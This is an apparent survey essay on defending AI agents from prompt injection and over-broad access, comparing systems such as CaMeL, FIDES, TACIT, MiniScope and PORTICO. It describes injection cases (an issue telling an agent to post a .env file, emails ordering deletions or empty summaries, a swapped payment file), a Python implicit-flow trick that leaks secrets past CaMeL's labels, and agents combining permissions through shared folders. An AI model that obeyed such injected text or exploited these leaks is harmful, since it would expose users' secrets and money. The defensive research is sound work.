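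An attacker may still change the data the program uses. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever the report names as project lead, the program has to take the recipient from the report. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. The CaMeL paper calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and don't give a program access to anything.

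CaMeL and TACIT treat different models as trusted. CaMeL treats its planner as trusted because the planner reads no untrusted text, and it limits the damage its reader can do by giving the reader no tools. TACIT treats the model that reads the secrets as trusted, but not the one that writes the code.

### The cost of CaMeL's checks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on.

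Smaller models do worse, because they often can't write a program that runs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 openly available models, most of them small enough for a single machine. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for agents without a defense, and used about 94,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task instead of 28,000. With one model, 68% of the attempts produced no runnable program.

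CaMeL fails safely when the model writes a bad program, since the user loses only the task. Progent let 676 attacks through in the same tests, because a bad policy written by the model permits the attack.

Costs can be higher when agents operate a desktop through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares defenses on 17 such tasks. Model fees came to $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses labels.

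### Leaks through the path not taken

Security researchers call the ideal guarantee *noninterference*. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two starting states that differ only in secret data, and let *P*(*s*) be everything an outsider can observe when the program starts from *s*. Noninterference requires *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂) for every such pair.

Labels that a system updates as a program runs can fall short of this. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's do, with a trick that dates from the 1970s:

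```python
low = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

Suppose `balance` is secret and above the threshold. The program sets `low` to false, and CaMeL labels `low` as secret because the change depended on the balance. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email. With a low balance the program sends no email, so the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

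Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's mechanism for rerunning failed programs sits outside the part that tracks labels, so repeated attempts can reveal a secret one bit at a time. To use the trick above, an attacker would have to get such code into the program, which the privileged model writes without seeing untrusted text. The trick therefore doesn't break CaMeL's usual setup, but it shows that labels alone don't guarantee secrecy.

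Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Because language models give random answers, this form requires that the probabilities of what an outsider sees stay the same when only the secret data changes. It doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. A proof checker has verified the theorem for the same interpreter that runs the agents.

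The Randori agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Part of the difference comes from looser rules. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its programs can mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. Without this option, the score fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

Garby and colleagues also report that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would contain. Fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to defeat these attacks, so a near-perfect score is weaker evidence that the labels work than it appears to be.

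Fixing the plan protects only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one CaMeL agent sends a request to another, the request can include text the first agent treats as untrusted. The second agent then plans from that text as if a user had written it. Their extension sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the extension.

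### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that need to see some results before deciding what to do next. Its main model calls tools in the usual loop. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The agent takes these steps:

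1. It reads the emails, and FIDES stores the text in a variable.
2. It has a quarantined model answer whether there is a meeting request, with only "true" or "false" allowed as output.
3. It looks at that answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker who wrote one of the emails can make the answer in step 2 wrong, but can't fit an instruction into a single "true" or "false". FIDES therefore includes a value's type in its label, so a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted true-or-false answer but refuse one based on untrusted text.

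With checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks with GPT-4o, while the ordinary agent completed 37.5% and 20.0% under the same checks. No attack in AgentDojo got past FIDES's policies. But Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if the benchmark used it for at least one attack, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

FIDES also doesn't aim for noninterference. It tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference impractical because it would in effect forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

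In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub. A public report contains an injected instruction to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post it as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so changes the conversation's label to private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the post or refers it to a person.

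If nobody has labeled a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because a forgotten label lets data through. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether to change the default. Even deliberate labels can be wrong. GitHub's MCP server can label files from private repositories as trusted, but an employee may have pasted an outsider's text into one of them.

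### Approving each part of an action

A single action can combine values that deserve different amounts of trust. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent that repairs software after reading an error log. The log is the right source for the name of the file that failed, but it shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses, whether a change has approval or how often to retry.

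Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, runs an action only if three conditions hold:

- Each protected argument comes from a trusted source, or trusted code has checked it for that one argument. A file path from the log may fill the `path` field but not the `approved` field.
- Trusted code has approved the exact effect. For a code change, the approval covers one change to one version of the project.
- The action has its own permission to happen, which CXI uses up when the action runs.

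All three refer to the same record of the action, so an approval for one change can't be reused for another. AgentCap also traces where protected arguments come from, but CXI adds approval of effects.

In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized argument, effect or call got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 tasks, in 73 the agent's output was unreadable, in 61 CXI had no approved effect to run, and in 35 CXI ran an approved action that didn't solve the task.

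In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model has to list every call that changes something before it reads any tool result. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount and destination appears word for word in the user's request, and no model writes any of the rules. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used about 17,000 tokens per task. It completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL did with the same small models. It often failed because the model had left a necessary call off the list.

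### Labels on data or capabilities on code

Both approaches restrict what happens to data after the agent has permission to read it. On AgentDojo, CaMeL and TACIT completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro: TACIT | o4-mini-high: CaMeL | o4-mini-high: TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
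| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues used the figures CaMeL's designers reported and consider the two ranges comparable. But CaMeL did better in most of these tests, leading by more than 28 points on office work with o4-mini-high, though it had one very low score in travel.

TACIT's advantage is that the compiler checks a whole program before it runs, including branches that won't run. The trick with `low` and `rich` fails inside the wrapper, because a function there can't send an email and its result stays wrapped whichever branch it follows. Agents can also write almost any Scala program, whereas CaMeL's version of Python doesn't let them define functions.

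Labels can express finer rules than TACIT's wrapper, which records that data is classified but not who may read it. A developer would have to extend TACIT to let the agent discuss the sales figures with Priya but not with Marco. Labels also work with existing tools, because Microsoft adds them to the MCP messages that harnesses and tools already exchange, while TACIT needs a typed Scala version of each tool.

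Odersky and colleagues object that systems like CaMeL lose a value's label once the value enters a model's conversation as text. The objection applies less to FIDES, which labels the whole conversation, although its agents can then no longer use some tools.

Strict policies still keep agents from completing some tasks when code is type-checked in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a Haskell-based system that runs agent code only if it passes a type checker. Garby and colleagues report that the system completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without data-flow policies and 8 with them, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues observe that many of the tasks require moving data in ways that no secure policy would allow. If so, better tracking won't make those tasks possible, and somebody has to approve an exception or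 leave them undone.

A system could also combine the two approaches by checking types before a program runs and then checking labels on tool results that nobody could have known in advance.

### False but permitted summaries

Neither approach checks whether the content of a message is true. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. If the model follows it, the agent sends the empty summary to the right person through the right tool. In the office job, a hidden line could similarly make the model report a loss as a profit.

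Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also require the text of a message to be trusted. The agent then couldn't do the job it was given, which is to send a summary of emails from outsiders. A developer can limit the damage by having the model summarize each report separately, so that a line hidden in one can't change the summary of another.

The same problem arises when the user asks an agent to follow a document. One banking task in AgentDojo is to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker replaces the contents of the file. The agent then pays the account named in the file, as the user asked. Two of 1,296 attempted attacks on Randori succeeded, and both were of this kind. CaMeL is not designed to prevent such attacks. CapLite would ask the user to confirm the account, which helps only if the user can recognize the wrong one.

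## Deciding what to grant and for how long

A virtual machine with one shared folder protects the user's saved passwords only if the user picks a folder that doesn't contain them. If the user gives Claude Cowork the whole home directory because that is quicker than finding the reports, the agent can reach the passwords even though the virtual machine's boundary is working correctly. Sandboxes, tables of references and type checkers all enforce whatever access somebody has granted, even if it is more than the task needs.

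*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, and that nobody can tell what it is until a user or another program makes a request. A policy fixed in advance therefore has to cover everything anyone might ever ask of the program. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro want systems to grant access when each request is made instead.

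### Granting a file by picking it

When a user chooses a file in an "Open" dialog, the choice shows which file the program needs. In the *powerbox* pattern, the same choice also grants access to that file. Miller and colleagues describe two systems that work this way: CapDesk, a desktop written in the language E, and Polaris, an experimental Hewlett-Packard package that confined ordinary Windows programs. With Polaris, a user opens a spreadsheet like this:

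1. Polaris starts Excel in a separate account that has almost no access to the user's files.
2. The user clicks "Open" in Excel.
3. Polaris replaces Excel's dialog with one from the powerbox, a separate process that can see all the user's files.
4. The user picks `budget.xls`.
5. Polaris copies the file into a folder that Excel's account can use, and a synchronizer copies any changes back to the original.

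Excel never gets permission to use the original file, but it has authority to change that file until the synchronizer stops. The user sees an ordinary dialog and doesn't have to answer a security question. Excel also needs files that the user doesn't pick each time, such as fonts and its own program files, so Polaris grants access to those once, during setup.

About 25 Hewlett-Packard employees used an early release of Polaris, and it protected several of them when viruses ran inside confined programs. But Polaris didn't limit the network, so a virus in a confined Excel could still send the open spreadsheet to a competitor. It also worked badly with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, because the user had picked only the first one.

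Cowork's folder selection resembles a powerbox, but people mostly give agents their tasks in words. A request like "Summarize the quarterly reports" has to be interpreted before it identifies any files. If the model interprets it, the model in effect chooses its own grant. A harness can leave the choice to the user by opening a file dialog whenever the agent needs something new. The agent that found a hotel charge above an unfamiliar limit could then ask for the expense policy, and the user would pick that one document without granting access to the rest of the shared drive. The user still has to recognize when a request doesn't fit the task, because an injected instruction could make the agent ask for the payroll file and give a plausible reason.

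Some programs need broad access even for routine work. Miller and colleagues consider the email program the worst case among programs ordinary people use, because even the minimum authorities it needs are dangerous in combination. For example, it needs a connection to a mail server, which the user would grant permanently instead of for each message. An agent that answers email needs the same authorities.

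### Computing the least access for a plan

Software can also determine what to grant. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. Each OAuth scope in these services allows a fixed set of operations, called methods. MiniScope takes these sets from the services' public documentation.

The agent first submits a plan that lists the methods it wants to call. A solver then chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, the solver minimizes

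Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. Suppose a plan has to list events and read the user's settings, and a calendar offers these three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Events | List events, get one event | 2 |
| Settings | Read settings | 1 |
| Read everything | All of the above, and list calendars | 4 |

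The solver picks the first two, which total 3. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached by more than one route through the scopes, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the narrowest set of scopes overall.

If the plan needs scopes the agent doesn't have, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, for this session or always. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the real credential itself.

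Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to the latest email, and that email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly computes that the least access this corrupted plan needs is full access to Gmail. As with Progent, the defense then depends on the user noticing that a reply shouldn't require permission to delete.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real services. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. They also had five models choose the scopes. GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more methods than MiniScope's on average, depending on the kind of task, and Qwen 3's allowed 28% to 119% more. Asking a model to choose cost about six cents more per request.

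The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes allowing 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its Gmail and calendar connectors offered only tools for reading but requested permission to change and delete data. Correcting such grants doesn't require predicting what an agent will do, because the list of tools is fixed.

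MiniScope can't grant anything narrower than the service's own scopes. Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 methods, so an attacker may be able to redirect an agent to a different method, or a different recipient, within a scope the user has already granted. MiniScope's measure of a scope's size is also crude, because it counts methods regardless of what they do. A scope with one method that erases everything counts as smaller than a scope with five methods that only read, although Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure. Two sets of scopes can also tie, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. If one set exposes the user's contacts and another with the same number of methods exposes the calendar, counting methods doesn't settle which to grant.

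### Grants that end

An agent may need a file for ten minutes of a three-hour job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for access that outlasts the reason for it. Checking each call doesn't necessarily remove such access, because the rules may still allow a call long after the agent has stopped needing the access. *CreepScope* (2026) also distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping access minimal over time.

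Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and enforces a contract for each task. In the main example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. Simplified, the contract looks like this:

```
at the start:  src/api.py, tests/test_api.py    read and write
on request:    src/serialization.py             read and write
               tests/test_serialization.py      read
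until:         tests pass, subgoal complete, or phase ends
never:         notes/packaging.md, any network host
```

When the agent reaches the second file, it requests access. PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues handles that work only for those files and only during this grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of options and refuses any later attempt to use them. The tests count only if PORTICO started them. The model can't end or extend a grant just by writing that it has finished a subgoal. Shell commands go through the same check, and PORTICO refuses any command it can't classify unless somebody approves it.

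Santos-Grueiro tested the design on small software projects with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Seventeen scenarios placed tempting but forbidden files within reach, and 37 other tasks often required files outside the initial grant.

| Access | Runs that broke the contract (first group) | Tasks completed (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
| A fixed list of permitted items | 82% | 97% |
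| A coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, initial grant only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO, with grants on request | 0% | 87% |

The last two rows show how much is lost with a narrow grant and how much of that loss requests can recover. The zeros are less informative, because PORTICO enforced the same contract that was used to count violations. They show that enforcement worked, but not that anyone could write a good contract for a new task. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

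To isolate the effect of ending access, he compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all 10 runs. Afterwards, the agent could reread the file in all 10 runs without withdrawal and in none with PORTICO. This follows almost directly from the design, so it mostly confirms that the program works as intended.

Early withdrawal also stopped some legitimate work. In another 42 trials on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted the whole task. Some contracts ended access too soon or offered no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask again.

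Withdrawing a grant can also fail because another grant covers the same access. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, notes that two permissions may overlap. If a user has granted an agent access to all of 2026 in a calendar and also to October, removing the October grant changes nothing. In AC4A, the user is responsible for managing such overlaps.

### Asking a person to approve

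PORTICO's contracts and MiniScope's prompts both depend on somebody judging well, and commercial agents rely on people's judgment even more. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. They found that the products often made users choose between frequent approval requests and automatic review by a language model, which users could neither see into nor control much. They found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser.

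How carefully developers review an agent's code is a poor guide to how carefully they review its requests for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

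Of the seven types of action the survey covered, developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets, but 21% still often approved this without close review. For internet access and connections to outside services, the figure was 36%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at approval requests.

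Wu and colleagues asked people to describe their own habits and didn't observe any decisions, so the survey doesn't show how many harmful actions anyone approved. The sample also wasn't representative of all developers, and a quick approval can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless. The survey still gives good reason to doubt that an approval means somebody has understood the request.

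Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without careful review, including destructive commands. The diffs may have made them more careful, though the survey doesn't establish this. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should show in advance which files or resources an action will change.

Some systems learn from past approvals so that they can prompt users less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep granting access that the user had approved carelessly.

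Rules that users write in advance don't necessarily work better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written beforehand blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Even so, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

Microsoft met the same problem with its Azure SRE Agent, which has access to companies' live systems. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from a year in production in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Standing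 credentials, which stay valid whether or not the agent needs them, let it work alone but increase the risk.

Mehta and Agarwal would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and make many more of the other actions safe enough to run without it. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, because of a poisoned log entry or its own mistake, so they put the controls in the surrounding runtime, where the agent can't inspect or influence them. Reviewers then get fewer requests, and a person who sees three a day can read them more carefully than one who sees three hundred. Somebody still has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to need human review.

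### Passing access to other agents

Agents increasingly divide a job among sub-agents. In an object-capability system, each sub-agent would start with only the references its parent chose to pass on, weakened where possible, so it would start with no rights that its parent lacks. Miller and colleagues describe the same pattern inside ordinary software. A user gives an email program some access, and the program's first module divides this access among the other modules, so that the encryption library can't read the address book.

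The subset rule still lets a parent pass on far more than the job needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which adds a second limit. Before the agent reads any project files or tool results, the host uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a ceiling for the whole task. Later, when an agent starts a sub-agent, it specifies the sub-agent's role and job and proposes a grant in the same call. An instruction hidden in a file can't affect the ceiling, which is already set, but it might lead the agent to propose more than the sub-agent needs, up to that ceiling.

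Agents may also be able to do things together that none of them can do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine. Suppose the finance agent can read confidential reports but can't send email, and the marketing agent can send email but can't read the reports. Each grant looks safe, but if both agents can use a shared folder, the finance agent can put a report there and the marketing agent can send it to a journalist. Neither has exceeded its permissions, but together they have the authority to publish confidential reports, much as Bob could read a file through Alice.

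If sub-agents get all their access from one parent, they can't together have more access than the parent had. They can still undo a separation the parent intended. For example, a parent might have one sub-agent read reports and another send email, so that an instruction hidden in a report can't cause an email to be sent. This achieves little if the sub-agent that reads can pass instructions to the one that sends.

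A rule that no agent may hold two particular rights together doesn't catch such cases, because each agent holds only one. The rule has to cover the combined rights of every group of agents that can communicate. The graph argument can be used to find those groups if the graph includes shared folders, message queues and anything else that carries data between agents. In a company where most agents can write to the same few places, there may be only one group.

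### Work whose needs nobody can list

Narrow grants suit the office job because its needs are known in advance. An agent investigating why a website is failing may need any of a hundred logs, and it learns which one only by reading another. A narrow policy stops this work, but one broad enough for every investigation restricts little. With only PORTICO's initial grants, the agent completed 21% of the tasks in the second group, even though somebody had written a contract for each task.

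Refusals and interruptions also affect what people grant next time. Miller and colleagues predicted in 2005 that adding access piece by piece would overwhelm users with security dialogs. *AgentBound* (2025), which describes a system for limiting tool servers, notes that users must approve permissions on every run if the permissions keep changing, as when an agent works in a new folder each time. People who tire of this can approve everything or switch the limits off. Zhu and colleagues observe that users who set up their own agents often grant too much access for convenience. A strict policy could therefore leave an agent with more access than a looser one that people tolerate.

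Few studies measure this drawback. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure these. Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden by simulating three months of Gmail requests from different kinds of user. MiniScope had to ask for confirmation on 18% to 60% of the requests. A simulated cautious user saw a quarter as many prompts as they would have if each method had needed separate approval. But a language model wrote the requests and played that user, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real people would lose patience.

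One reply to the objection is to let the agent request permissions it turns out to need. PORTICO's grants on request recovered most of the tasks that its initial grants had blocked. AC4A shows the user exactly which permission a refused action still lacks, so that the user can add it and the agent can try again. Requests postpone the decision until more is known. If the contract already covers a request, the result depends on the contract writer's judgment. If it doesn't, the user has to judge an unexpected request in the middle of other work, which is when the survey suggests that people may look least closely.

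Another option is to make mistakes easy to undo. A harness can have the agent edit a copy of the files, keep old versions, or hold outgoing email for an hour. The agent can then have wide access to whatever somebody can restore. Of the 175 developers who told Wu and colleagues what would make them give agents more autonomy, 19% mentioned ways to limit or reverse damage, 34% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, and 66% wanted more reliable work.

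Undoing a change requires somebody to notice it in time, and the old versions must be out of the agent's reach. Someone also has to classify actions correctly. An agent that can both read files and send messages can leak what it reads, and a leak is among the hardest effects to reverse, much harder than a deletion. This risk is easy to miss because reading itself changes nothing.

The third reply lets a trained model decide within a fixed outer limit. In Noyan's proposal, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an employee's or agent's role sets a ceiling on each grant, a classifier selects what the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations. If the ceiling is *R* and the classifier selects *T*, the agent receives at most *R* ∩ *T*, less anything that would complete a forbidden combination.

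With this design, a mistaken or manipulated classifier can't grant anything outside *R*. Inside *R*, the company relies on the classifier's judgment, just as it relies on the agent's judgment when it gives the agent written instructions. Safety therefore depends heavily on how large *R* is, and open-ended work pushes companies to make it large. The classifier should see as little untrusted text as possible, since an instruction that misleads the agent might mislead the classifier too.

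A company could use all three replies for the expense agent. The ceiling might include travel receipts, the company policy folder and draft expense claims, but not payroll or the rest of the drive. A classifier could grant access to any policy document without asking the user, and the agent could freely edit drafts because the harness keeps earlier versions. The user would pick any other file in a dialog and approve the final claim before the agent submits it. An instruction hidden in a receipt could still make the agent read the wrong policy or write a bad draft, but a false claim could be paid only if the user approved it.
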